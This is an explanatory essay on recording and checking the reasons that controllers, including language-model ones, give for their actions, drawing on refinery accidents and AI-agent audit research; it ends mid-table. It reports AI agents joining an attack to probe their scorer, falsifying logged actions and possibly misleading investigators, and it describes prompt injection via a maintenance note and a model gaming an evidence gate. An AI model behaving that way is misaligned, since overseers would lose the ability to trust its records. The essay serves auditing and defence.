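When nobody writes the reason down, investigators have to reconstruct it. Early on 23 March 2005, the night shift at BP's Texas City refinery filled a distillation tower until its level transmitter read 99 percent, although the start-up procedure called for 50. An explosion later that day killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board worked out why the level was so high from interviews and from computer records of the previous 19 start-ups. In those start-ups, the high-level alarm had been active for more than 50 hours and the low-level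 alarm for just over five. Operators explained that the level tended to drop sharply during start-up, and that losing it could damage equipment downstream. A sentence or two in the log would have saved the investigators some work. It might also have alerted the engineers and supervisors, who said they hadn't known about the practice.

### One line in the Texas City logbook

After filling the tower, the night shift stopped the start-up and left the day shift to resume it, which the procedure didn't provide for. The operator who filled the tower worked from a satellite control room and didn't record which steps he had completed. He briefly told his supervisor and a colleague in the central control room what he had done, and left about an hour early. The central logbook had one line about the filling: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with."

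ISOM is the isomerisation unit, "raff" is short for raffinate, a flammable liquid, and "pack" is refinery jargon for "fill". The second "raff" seems to mean the equipment that handles the liquid. The day operator took the entry to mean that only the tower contained liquid, when the heat exchangers and piping were full too. The colleague who handed over to him hadn't done the filling and could add little. (The Chemical Safety Board itself gives the line in two versions, the other being "Packed raff with raff".)

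The entry doesn't mention the level in the tower, the steps still to do, or the reason for stopping. It also doesn't mention that a second high-level alarm had failed to sound during the night, which its author couldn't have recorded because nobody had noticed.

Later that morning, the day operator closed the valve through which heavy raffinate left the tower, because he believed he had been told not to send it to storage. The colleague who gave the spoken instruction believed he had been talking about light raffinate. Neither the logbook nor the procedure contained the instruction, so nobody could look it up.

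A better logbook entry might not have prevented the explosion. The Chemical Safety Board found many other failures, including tired staff and badly calibrated instruments. Shortly after one o'clock, the transmitter showed a level of about 8 feet when the liquid was at 158 feet. The day operator would have believed the transmitter no matter what the night shift had written.

Logs from Texas City helped the investigators in one respect. The evening before, someone had noted in a tank area logbook, for an entirely different purpose, that a heavy raffinate tank was filling up. The entry supported the conclusion that the two men had misunderstood each other.

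Other records were false. A supervisor initialled the start-up procedure to confirm that technicians had checked the alarms and instruments, when they hadn't tested most of the alarms. A trainee signed off many tasks on a trainer's orders without knowing whether anyone had done them. Such entries are worse than blanks, because a blank might have led somebody to ask whether the work had been done.

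### Headings and checklists

BP already had evidence about poor logbooks from another of its refineries, at Grangemouth in Scotland. *Safe Communication at Shift Handover* (Adamson, Lardner and Miller, 1995) describes the programme that resulted. According to the Chemical Safety Board, operators at Grangemouth wrote in lined notebooks with no guidance on what to include. Some wrote a lot and others hardly anything. The entries mostly described what had happened, with little about what the next shift should do and nothing about safety problems with the unit.

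The refinery then designed a new logbook with its operators. It had required categories for safety, maintenance and technical problems, unfinished work and remarks, and authors had to sign it. Afterwards, operators wrote more about maintenance and technical problems, pointed out safety issues, and recorded times more consistently. HSE, the British safety regulator, also recommends involving users in any change to a handover method. Texas City doesn't appear to have learned anything from Grangemouth.

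Wilkinson and Lardner (2013) reviewed the field in *Shift Handover After Buncefield* and found little new original research. *Effective Shift Handover*, by Plocher, Yin and colleagues, reports one of the few controlled experiments. Ten pairs of operators from a refinery in Durban worked on a simulated distillation unit. In each pair, one operator dealt with a power failure or a burst steam line, shut the unit down, kept the log and handed over to the other, who restarted it. The two then swapped roles for the other scenario.

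The first handover used the refinery's ordinary logbook, which had general headings such as "Safety" and "Equipment". The second used a logbook with specific sub-headings taken from a checklist. If a sub-heading didn't apply, the operator had to acknowledge that there was nothing to report.

| Measure | Ordinary logbook | Checklist logbook | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected items that appeared in the log | 57% | 76% | below 0.02 |
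| Items the next operator recalled | 42% | 51% | 0.12 |
| Questions answered correctly during start-up | 49% | 56% | 0.11 |
| Length of the handover | 280 seconds | 324 seconds | 0.13 |

Logs were clearly fuller with the checklist. It's less clear that the next operator understood more, since neither the recall result nor the questions result met the researchers' own significance threshold of 0.10. The evidence may be stronger than that suggests, because the p-values look like those of a two-sided test, and the one-sided test the researchers describe would give about 0.06. A bigger problem is that every pair used the checklist second, so practice with the simulator could explain some of the improvement. Plocher and colleagues expected practice to make little difference to such experienced operators. The study also came from a consortium led by Honeywell and used Honeywell's own logging software.

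The 51 percent figure may be the most useful one for designing an explanation log. Even with the better logbook, operators had forgotten or never taken in about half of the items immediately after the handover. Somebody will therefore often need to look up a written reason later, and it should make sense without the handover conversation.

Checklists could work less well for language models than for people. People who are busy or unsure tend to leave a field empty, and a reader can learn something from that. A language model asked to fill in "alternatives considered" will nearly always write something, whether or not it considered any.

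### Stock phrases and hindsight

A quick test for an empty reason is whether it would fit equally well if the controller had done the opposite. "Feed adjusted to maintain safe and efficient operation" fails because it could explain either an increase or a decrease in feed. People write such phrases too, especially at the end of a twelve-hour shift, but a language model can produce one for every action throughout the year.

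One of the explanations that Hewlett Packard Enterprise published of a cooling controller ends by mentioning environmental compliance, uptime and social benefits. The expert who reviewed it complained that it didn't explain why the coolant was divided among the servers the way it was.

Hindsight is harder to spot because it improves an explanation. The day operator at Texas City watched the level reading fall for more than three hours and believed it, since he expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up. If he had written "level coming down as expected" at noon, the entry would have been wrong about the tower but an accurate record of what he believed. By two o'clock, after the explosion, he could not have honestly written the same entry. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how likely that outcome had seemed beforehand,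 and are largely unaware of doing so.

A language model can have the same advantage if the software gives it later data. Suppose the reactor's temperature reached 83 °C at 03:40, and someone asked at 04:00 why the feed had fallen at 03:14:07. A model given the whole night's readings might answer that the controller was keeping the temperature within its normal band. That sounds even better than "reactor temperature rising", but the controller had no reading above 82.0 °C when it acted.

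### Do people check the reasons they read?

People sometimes respond to a reason without paying much attention to its content. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had experimenters ask people at a photocopier to let them go first. When the experimenters had only five pages to copy, 60 percent of people agreed if given no reason, 94 percent if told the experimenter was in a rush, and 93 percent if told "because I have to make copies", which adds no information. With 20 pages, 24 percent agreed whether they were given the empty reason or none, and 42 percent agreed when given the real one. So people did pay attention to the reason when agreeing meant a longer wait.

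Psychologists call such reasons *placebic*. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband and colleagues (2019) had thirty people use a nutrition recommender that gave real explanations, placebic ones or none. People reported about as much trust with placebic explanations as with real ones. The study was small, and the effect isn't universal, since even proper explanations didn't significantly raise trust in Winikoff's experiment.

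Whether explanations lead people to accept wrong advice matters more than how much trust people report. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer questions from a law-school admission test. An AI about as accurate as the participants advised them, with or without an explanation. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

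Explanations do sometimes help people reject wrong advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. They followed wrong advice less often when the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice much easier to check. The results suggest that people decide whether checking is worth the effort, and that explanations help when they reduce that effort.

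None of these participants ran a plant. Experienced operators know their process and have more to lose than someone solving mazes, but they also have less time and may have seen the controller be right many times. It seems reasonable to apply the point about checking to operators, though probably not the percentages. An operator can check "cooling-water flow down to 30 m³/h" on the trend display or by phoning a colleague in the field, whereas "Feed reduced to keep the reactor within safe limits" doesn't give a specific reading to check.

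### When is a reason worth its cost?

*Explanations for Human-on-the-Loop* (Li, Adepu and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to calculate whether an explanation is worth giving to an operator who supervises an automated system and can step in when a decision looks wrong. It describes an explanation by its *content* (the information it gives about the decision), its *effect* on the operator's judgement, and its *cost*, which includes the delay while the operator takes it in. Probabilistic model checking then determines whether the expected outcome is better with the explanation or without it. Li and colleagues evaluated the method on a realistic industrial control system that adapts its own behaviour.

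A much simpler version for the reactor shows what is at stake. Let q be the share of feed cuts that are correct. An operator overrides a correct cut with probability a, which costs €10,000 on average, and leaves a wrong one in place with probability b, which costs €4,000 in lost production. A wrong cut could be one that the controller made because of a faulty flow meter. If reading and checking the reason costs c, the expected loss per cut is

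L = q × a × 10,000 + (1 − q) × b × 4,000 + c

The next table uses invented numbers to compare three cases. The vague reason makes operators accept more cuts of both kinds, as in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The checkable reason leads them to look at the flow meter.

| Reason on the screen | a | b | c | Loss if 90% of cuts are correct | Loss if 50% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
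| None | 20% | 50% | €0 | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| Vague | 10% | 80% | €50 | €1,270 | €2,150 |
| Checkable | 10% | 20% | €300 | €1,280 | €1,200 |

If the controller is usually right, even a vague reason pays for itself, because it stops operators from overriding good decisions. Checking hardly matters in this case, and a checkable reason is €10 worse than a vague one. If the controller is right only half the time, a vague reason is worse than none, and a checkable one saves €800.

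A plant that tries out vague reasons during normal operation might find that operators work better with them and mistakenly keep them for upsets, when the controller meets unfamiliar conditions and is more likely to be wrong. Reasons also cost more to read during upsets, because the operator has more urgent things to do. If checking cost €1,200, even the checkable reason would be worse than none, at €2,100.

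Long explanations also take more of the operator's time. Engineers usually define an alarm flood as more than ten new alarms for one operator in ten minutes. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, reading ten 120-word explanations would take half that time. A controller that produces long explanations should therefore show the operator one line that includes a value, and save the rest for people who can read it the next day.

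The calculation is only as accurate as its values for a and b. A plant would have to measure these with its own operators, preferably on a simulator and with some wrong decisions mixed in.

### Looking for a motive in 1,300 transcripts

Investigators have more time than operators, but they can also face far more text. The largest published example is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The case was not industrial. In July 2026, hundreds of language-model agents that OpenAI was running on a cyber-security test took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigators tried to establish why the agents had acted, largely from what the agents had written.

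Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted for one another, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw written reasoning.

A record of the actions alone would have suggested that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to know how the automated scorer worked. It based this partly on an analysis of 100 agents that joined in during the busiest hour. Counting every motive an agent showed, 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 in helping their peers. The main motive appeared to be understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30.

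The agents' reasoning also showed that many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to come across something useful. A form that required a goal would probably have hidden this, because each agent would have entered one. Many agents also wrote that their actions were outside their task, which makes a simple misunderstanding unlikely, although METR based this finding on a sample of only 10 to 30 transcripts.

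These conclusions are uncertain mainly because nobody could read all the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. The investigators had AI agents read most of the text, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was also hard to check. METR didn't have time to inspect the classification of motives carefully, and thinks the two main motives are often hard to tell apart.

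The AI readers also made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a plainly malicious and deceptive action without making clear that it was either. The model that did the reading, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also behind about 5 percent of the agents under investigation, and METR couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. A plant that used its controller's own model to summarise the controller's log after an accident would have the same problem.

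The records had gaps, and agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though apparently only as small tests. Even a complete record would only have shown the motives that the agents wrote down, which may differ from their actual motives. Outside readers can check even less, because OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning.

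## What must be stored beside a written reason to reconstruct an action?

To check a written reason, an investigator needs other records to compare it with. If the log gives "reactor temperature rising" as the reason for a feed cut, those records should show the readings the controller received and whether anything changed its command on the way to the valve. Plants usually store some of this data already, but in separate systems with separate clocks, and sometimes as corrected values that the controller never received.

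### One complete record

Suppose a language-model controller cut the reactor's feed. Such a controller needs a longer record than a fixed rule does, because its output also depends on its instructions, on earlier text and sometimes on chance. A complete record could look like this:

| Field | Entry for the feed cut | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 5072 | Whether a neighbouring record is missing |
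| Inputs as the controller received them | Cooling-water flow 30 m³/h, previously 40; reactor temperature 82.0 °C, previously 81.8 | What the controller could have responded to |
| Time and quality of each input | Flow 03:14:05.0, good; temperature 03:14:04.0, good | Whether a reading was old or doubtful |
| Software and model | Controller software 3.2; model file with fingerprint 5d0e… | Which program to rerun |
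| Instructions | Version 12, including Rule 17 | What the controller should have done |
| Memory | Event-log sentences from 03:04 to 03:14 | What else the model had in its prompt |
| Sampling settings | Most probable token at every step | Whether chance played a part |
| Proposed command | Feed 10.5 m³/h, 03:14:06.8 | What the model chose |
| Validator and interlocks | Validator version 7 passed it unchanged; no interlock active | Whether other software intervened |
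| Executed command | Feed 10.5 m³/h, 03:14:07.0 | What the equipment received |
| Measured result | Feed flow 10.5 m³/h, 03:14:19.0 | Whether the equipment obeyed |
| Rationale | "Reactor temperature rising" | The claim to test |
| Author and time of writing | The controller's own model, 03:14:06.5 | Whether the text could have influenced the command |

The stored inputs must be the values the controller received, even if they are later corrected. Suppose a controller cuts the feed at 03:14:07 because it receives a cooling water reading of 30 m³/h. The next morning, a technician measures the flow by hand, finds 40 m³/h, and corrects the historian. The correction is right, but anyone who later looks up 03:14:07 will see that the controller cut the feed while the cooling was normal. The plant should keep the original reading and add the correction as a new entry with its own author and time.

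Software between the sensor and the controller can also change a reading. If it averages the last two flow values to smooth out noise, and the meter shows 40 m³/h and then 30, the controller receives 35. Rule 17 cuts the feed when the flow is below 32, so it doesn't apply, but someone who had only the raw signal could conclude that it did.

Many control systems give each reading a quality flag, typically "good", "uncertain" or "bad". When the link to an instrument fails, the system may keep repeating the last value it received. A coolant flow reading of 40 m³/h that is ten minutes old and flagged "bad" is poor evidence that the reactor is being cooled.

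The log should identify the model by a fingerprint computed from the model file, because a supplier can update a model without changing its trade name. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the plant has no file to fingerprint and depends on the supplier to report the version truthfully and to keep old versions available.

What counts as memory depends on the controller. A PID controller has its accumulated integral, and a predictive controller has its forecasts. A language model has whatever earlier text the software puts into the prompt, including retrieved documents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says that reconstructing an incident requires the model's complete inputs, and recommends a separate log for each component so that investigators can assess what each one contributed. If an attacker had hidden an instruction in a maintenance note, a log containing only the note's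 title would be of little help.

Storing the sampling settings makes a rerun more likely to match the original, but the same prompt can still lead to different actions, as ASD's ACSC warns. It would therefore be useful to store the probabilities of the main alternatives too, where the supplier makes them available. These would show, without a rerun, whether the cut was an unlikely choice.

The proposed, executed and measured values are all 10.5 here, but all three should be stored because a command can fail to produce the intended result. In the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let the reactor's cooling water escape for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off. The operators mistook this record of the command for a record of the result and thought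 the valve had closed.

With all these fields filled in, the reader knows that the model wrote its reason half a second before issuing the command, so the reason could have influenced the command. The record still doesn't establish whether the temperature or the cooling water caused the cut, because the model received both. But it contains what an engineer needs to rerun the decision with one of those inputs changed.

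### Clocks and the order of events

The loss of cooling can only have caused the feed cut if it came first. In the record, the flow reading is from 03:14:05.0 and the command from 03:14:07.0, but these times may come from different clocks. If each clock can be wrong by up to 1.5 seconds, the true gap is anywhere from −1 to 5 seconds, and the command may have come before the reading. If each clock is accurate to 10 milliseconds, the reading came first. In general, time stamps t₁ and t₂ establish the order of two events only if

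t₂ − t₁ > ε₁ + ε₂

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the largest possible errors of the two clocks.

The blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada, is the standard example of what happens when recorders aren't synchronised. The official investigators had to put more than 800 events in order, such as lines disconnecting and generators shutting down. Most of these happened between 16:06 and 16:12. Much of the data had time stamps, but the sources applied them differently, and some clocks didn't follow standard time. ENR's *Unreliability continues to haunt the grid* reports that records placed some simultaneous events as much as seven minutes apart, longer than the period in which most of the events took place.

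The investigators took about four weeks to publish a timeline. It covered only the main events up to and during the cascade, and they didn't intend it to explain which events had caused which.

Better clocks would have solved only part of the problem. For many generators, the investigators couldn't tell whether the reported time was when the machine detected a fault or when it stopped supplying the grid, possibly several seconds later. Some owners gave so little information about their generators that the investigators thought they might never fully determine what had happened to all of them. A time stamp is only useful if the reader knows which event it marks, which is why the reactor's record has separate times for the reading, the rationale, the proposal, the execution and the result.

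The investigators recommended that recorders take their time from GPS satellites and stamp each event at the point where they observe it. They considered the cost relatively modest even then. Many plants instead distribute the time over their networks, which is usually accurate to within milliseconds. Logging when each clock last synchronised is useful, because a clock that loses its signal keeps running and its time stamps look as exact as before. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by 1.7 seconds a day, which is nearly as long as the gap between the lost cooling and the feed cut.

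Within one controller, a counter is more reliable than a clock for ordering events. If the program numbers every reading it takes and every command it sends, a reader of the log can tell which came first without comparing time stamps.

A log can also fall behind the events it describes. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident. The presidential commission found that the printer recording them ran more than two and a half hours late, and that it jammed at one point and lost information. A narrator model could develop a similar backlog. If it needed 10 seconds to explain each of 100 alarms that arrived together, it would finish the last explanation almost 17 minutes late. If that explanation were stamped only with the time it was written, it would appear in the log beside an unrelated later event. Each explanation should therefore include the number of the action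 it explains.

### What a hash chain proves

Someone who can edit an ordinary log file can change "flow 30" to "flow 40" without leaving an obvious trace. Append-only storage makes this harder because it allows entries to be added but not changed or deleted. An administrator may still be able to switch off the restriction or replace the whole disk.

A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text or file, and changing even one character produces a completely different hash. In a chain, each record's hash also covers the hash of the record before it:

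hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ recordₙ)

H is the hash function, for example SHA-256, and ‖ means that the program joins the two texts together. Here are two links from the reactor's log, with invented and much shortened hashes:

| Record | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5071 | 03:14:05.0, cooling-water flow 30 m³/h | 9e41… | 3b7c… |
| 5072 | 03:14:07.0, feed set to 10.5 m³/h, "reactor temperature rising" | 3b7c… | c208… |

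If someone changes the 30 in record 5071 to 40, the record's hash becomes, say, 61fa…, but record 5072 still contains the old hash, 3b7c…. To hide the change, they would have to recompute the hashes of record 5072 and every later record. A computer can do that quickly, so a chain held entirely by one party offers little protection against that party.

The usual remedy is to send the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals. If the plant sends c208… to its insurer at 03:15, the insurer can prove any later change to either record. The plant can still rewrite records made since the last hash was sent, so a plant that sends one once a day could rewrite most of a day's records.

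*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a version of this for AI agents that deposits its hashes on a public blockchain. It first combines the hashes of many records in a Merkle tree, which produces one hash for the whole batch. The operator can later show that one record belongs to the batch without revealing the others, which would suit a plant that wants to show an authority a single feed cut but not its entire recipe. The design is meant to add less than a millisecond per event and makes the deposit separately, so it shouldn't slow most control loops.

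Digital signatures add information about an entry's source. The recorder signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. This proves which key signed the entry, but not who used it. In a scenario from ASD's ACSC, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, inherits the agent's permissions, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks legitimate because every action was taken under the agent's trusted identity.

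None of these techniques can show that an entry is true. If "reactor temperature rising" was a false reason when the controller wrote it, the chain will show only that nobody has changed the entry since.

A hash chain can't show that a log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's harness, the software that runs the agent, kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the result is to be expected, since a chain built on a false log has no broken links. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal because it protects the events that reach the recorder but can't guarantee that all of them do.

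An incomplete log can still refute a claim. If a supplier claims that its controller never set the feed below 10.5 m³/h, one authentic command of 9.0 m³/h refutes the claim. A signed log without such a command doesn't confirm it, because the supplier may have left the command out. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, supporting such a claim requires independent records that would have shown any violation. In the reactor's case, the feed's flow meter could provide them.

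In security engineering, "integrity" often means only that nobody has altered the data, which a hash chain can establish. CEN's draft standard on logging defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, which is much more demanding. A supplier could truthfully advertise a log with integrity in the first sense and leave the customer believing it has the second.

There is a strong case against letting a controller keep the only log of its own actions. A software fault could corrupt both the action and the record of it, and an intruder who takes over the controller could change both. A language-model agent may also falsify entries, as METR found in some of the OpenAI transcripts. ASD's ACSC recommends several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports and system logs against each other.

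In a plant, a separate recorder can take sensor readings, commands and valve positions directly from the network, but only the controller or its narrator can supply the rationale. The recorder therefore has no second source for the rationale, which is the field that most needs an independent check.

### How much storage does it take?

A medium-sized plant might have 2,000 signals. If it stores each one every second as an 8-byte number, it needs

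2,000 × 8 × 86,400 = 1,382,400,000 bytes

or about 1.4 GB a day and 505 GB a year before compression. That would fit on an ordinary disk. Adding a one-byte quality flag to every value and one 8-byte time stamp to each second's readings raises the total to 568 GB a year. If every value has its own time stamp, the total is 1.07 TB.

The text from a language-model controller is usually smaller than that. One decision a minute, with 25,000 characters of prompt and output per decision, produces 13 GB a year. If long reasoning raises that to 400,000 characters per decision, the total is 210 GB a year, and someone may have to find one relevant sentence in it. ASD's ACSC recommends storage-efficient logging that doesn't lose critical information. An easy first step is to store each version of the standing instructions once and put only its hash in the individual records.

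Model files can take up more space than anything else. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each is 140 GB. A plant that updates such a model every month and keeps every version needs 1.68 TB a year, more than three times the space for the plain signals. Deleting old versions would save a lot of money but make it impossible to rerun old decisions.

Compression can also discard inputs needed to reconstruct an action. A historian that skips small changes may lose the one the controller responded to, whereas lossless compression reproduces every value exactly. A reasonable compromise is to let the historian skip small changes, but to store the exact inputs for every decision that changed a command. The plant should also store the inputs for some decisions that changed nothing, since an investigator may want to know why the controller did not change the feed at 03:13.

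### Old equipment

Many plants run controllers that are decades old, with little memory and no synchronised clock. Some of these controllers can't sign or even time-stamp a message. In Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that is still common, an ordinary reading doesn't include when it was taken.

Operators can often leave such a controller as it is and connect a separate device that records network traffic. In 2010 Thomas Morris and Kalyan Pavurapu described such a data logger as a retrofit for electrical substations. The logger can only add the time a message arrived, so its records should label it as the arrival time. If the controller reports its readings once a minute, a measurement could be almost a minute older than its time stamp.

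A listening device also misses values that never cross the network, such as a PID controller's integral term or the state of a rule's conditions. Engineers can sometimes add a few lines to the old program to copy these values to an output it already sends. On a safety controller, any such change would need a new review, and the better log may not justify that work.

Plants with old equipment can still record AI decisions, because the model usually runs on a modern server that sends set points to the old controllers. The server can record the model's inputs, instructions and output in full, even if the only evidence of what a valve did is one reading a minute. Missing fields should be marked "not available". If the software fills them with the commanded value instead, the record may show a valve as closed when it was only commanded to close, as the indicator light did at Three Mile Island.

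### Recorders for aircraft, cars, robots and agents

Other industries agreed long ago on what a recorder should contain. Flight data recorders entered service on larger aircraft in 1958, and modern ones record more than 1,000 parameters. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), they typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's event data recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds. Both then overwrite the oldest data. This works for a crash because it is sudden and obvious. In a plant, a cooling-water filter may clog over several weeks before anyone notices, and by then either recorder would have overwritten the data from when the clogging began.

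Conventional car recorders store what the vehicle and driver did, and rules for automated driving also require some reasons to be recorded. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires an entry when the system asks the driver to take over, with a coded cause such as a planned event or a system failure. A short list of codes can't express much, but it's easy to search and leaves little room for persuasive writing.

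In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an *ethical black box*, a robot's equivalent of a flight data recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicts that such a device would let investigators "discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision" by recording the internal states of its ethical reasoning. That is plausible for a robot whose ethical rules are written as explicit logic, but even a complete recording of a neural network's internal states would explain very little by itself.

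*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) gives a draft specification for a data recorder in robots that interact with people, but much of it would suit a plant. It has separate fields for the value commanded of a motor and the value the motor reached. Each record contains both the robot's time and the recorder's time, so an investigator can work out the difference between the clocks. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does.

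One log field holds both a four-digit decision code and a free-text reason. For a cut to the reactor's feed, it might contain "0017:reactor temperature rising". If 0017 stands for Rule 17, which is about cooling water, the code and the text don't match. A simple program could flag the mismatch, but not if the log held only free text.

The draft was a first version for discussion, and it has gaps. The decision field and all the sensor and motor fields are optional, presumably because robots differ so much, so a record with little more than two clock times and a checksum would conform. The specified checksum is non-cryptographic. It detects accidental damage, but anyone who deliberately edits a record can compute a new one. The record also has no field for who wrote the reason, or when.

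Winfield and colleagues also want robots to use the recorder to answer when a user asks, "Why did you just do that?" They concede in a footnote that the robot would then have to read its own black box, which breaks the rule that data flow only one way, into the recorder. The problem is worse with language-model controllers. In Xia and colleagues' production line, the event log goes into the model's next prompt, so a wrong entry can cause a wrong action. A plant could give the model a working copy of the log and store the copy kept as evidence where the model can't read or write to it.

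There are several proposals for AI agents but no settled standard. *Agent Flight Recorder* mentions a draft hash-chained audit format for agents from the IETF, the body that develops internet standards. It criticises the draft for having no outside deposit of hashes and no evaluation. Prompts can contain personal data or trade secrets, so *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests that companies publish redacted logs in incident reports and be prepared to give investigators more complete ones.

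*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has the broadest list. It advises developers to record an agent's inputs, tool use, outcomes and reasoning traces, including rejected plans. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software is responsible for keeping their records consistent. In a plant where one supplier's scheduling agent gives orders to another supplier's reactor controller, the responsible party would presumably be the plant operator or its systems integrator.

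The same list includes "the influence of retrieved information on decisions", which is harder to record than the other items. If the reactor's controller looked up a maintenance note before cutting the feed, software can copy the note into the log, but not the note's influence on the decision. The model can write a sentence about how the note affected its decision, but that would be another written reason to check. Otherwise, somebody has to remove the note from the prompt and run the model again to see whether the decision changes.

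## How can a logged reason be tested against the process that produced the action?

A written reason can be tested in several ways. The simplest is to look up a number in the historian. Another is to remove a note from the model's prompt and run the model again. The most demanding is to alter the model's internal calculations. This table lists the tests roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What the tester needs | What a pass shows |
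|---|---|---|
| Check the stated facts | Historian and event log | The facts are true |
| Compare reason and command | The log entry | The text fits the action |
| Predict new actions from the reason | New situations, and someone to make predictions | The reason is a good guide to the controller's behaviour |
| Remove the cited cause | A controller that can be rerun | The action depended on the cited cause |
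| Change a cause the text omits | The same, and an idea of what to change | The text didn't leave out that particular cause |
| Edit the reasoning | Reasoning written before the command | The command depended on the reasoning |
| Read or alter internal activations | The model's weights | The model represented the factor (reading) or used it (altering) |

### Checks that need only the records

A program checks the stated facts by comparing each one with the stored measurements and reporting the share that match. "Reactor temperature rising" contains one claim, which is true, so it scores 100 percent.

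Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, built a check on cited evidence into a simulated acetone plant supervised by language models. Software collects the current measurements, alarms and trends in a trusted ledger. The model must cite evidence for each command, and a gate rejects the command if the evidence isn't in the ledger or doesn't suit that type of command. The model's own diagnoses don't count as evidence, which is sensible because the model could otherwise cite itself.

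The gate can confirm that the cited evidence exists, but not that the model used it. When the gate rejects a record, the software returns error codes and suggested fixes, and the model can submit a corrected record. A model could therefore keep the same command and change only the evidence it cites until the record passes.

Comparing the logged reason with the command catches contradictions, such as "cooling restored, raising feed" logged with a command that cuts feed. The usual measure is the share of entries in which the two conflict. A program can compare directions and numbers, but free text may need a language model as judge. In one of Vyas and Mercangöz's configurations, a second call to the same model judges whether the command addresses the suspected fault and moves the process in the right direction. They warn that the two calls may make the same mistakes. Even a perfect judge would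 accept any of the dozens of reasons that fit a feed cut, whether or not it led to the cut.

### Predicting actions from the reason

A good explanation should help people predict what the controller will do next time. Researchers call this property *simulatability*. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested it on language models that answer questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader would expect it to say the same of penguins. The researchers had a language model write such follow-up questions, asked people to infer the answers from the explanation, and compared these with the model's actual answers:

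precision = (1/|C*|) × Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

C* is the set of new situations x′ for which the explanation implies an answer, h(x′) is the reader's prediction, and o(x′) is what the model does. The term in square brackets is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. A second measure, generality, is one minus the average similarity between the situations in C*, so a reason that applies only to near-identical cases scores low.

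Chen and colleagues told readers to treat the task as one of logical entailment, but readers still often disagreed about whether an explanation implied an answer. People reading a plant's logs would disagree in the same way. "Reactor temperature rising" suggests that the controller will cut the feed at the next rise, but not how large the rise has to be. "Feed adjusted to maintain safe operation" implies nothing about any new situation, so C* is empty and precision can't be calculated.

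An experienced engineer may predict the controller's behavior well without reading the reason. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the reader predict twice, first without the explanation and then with it, and credits the explanation only with the improvement. Predicting a set point is easier than predicting free text, because an explanation can rarely narrow free text to a single output, as *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out.

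This test's main weakness is that a false reason can still produce correct predictions, so the score depends heavily on who picks the situations. Suppose an engineer finds ten past nights on which the reactor lost cooling and warmed up. A reader who believes the logged reason, "reactor temperature rising", predicts ten feed cuts, all correctly. The engineer then adds ten simulated cases in which the temperature rises while the cooling water stays at 40 m³/h. The reader again predicts ten cuts, but the controller makes none, and precision drops from 100 to 50 percent.

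### Replaying the feed cut

The replay test runs the controller again on the stored situation, with the cited cause removed. The effect of a cause X on an action A is

effect of X = P(A | original situation) − P(A | X removed)

where P is the share of replays in which the controller takes the action.

All the numbers in this example are invented. An engineer loads the stored inputs, model, instructions and memory of the language-model controller that cut the reactor's feed at 03:14:07. The controller proposes commands, but nothing sends them to the plant. The engineer decides beforehand to count any set point below 11.0 m³/h as a cut, and runs three versions of the situation 100 times each:

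| Situation | Temperature (°C) | Cooling water (m³/h) | Cuts in 100 replays | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8, then 82.0 | 40, then 30 | 97 | 91.5 to 99.0% |
| Temperature rise removed | 81.8 throughout | 40, then 30 | 96 | 90.2 to 98.4% |
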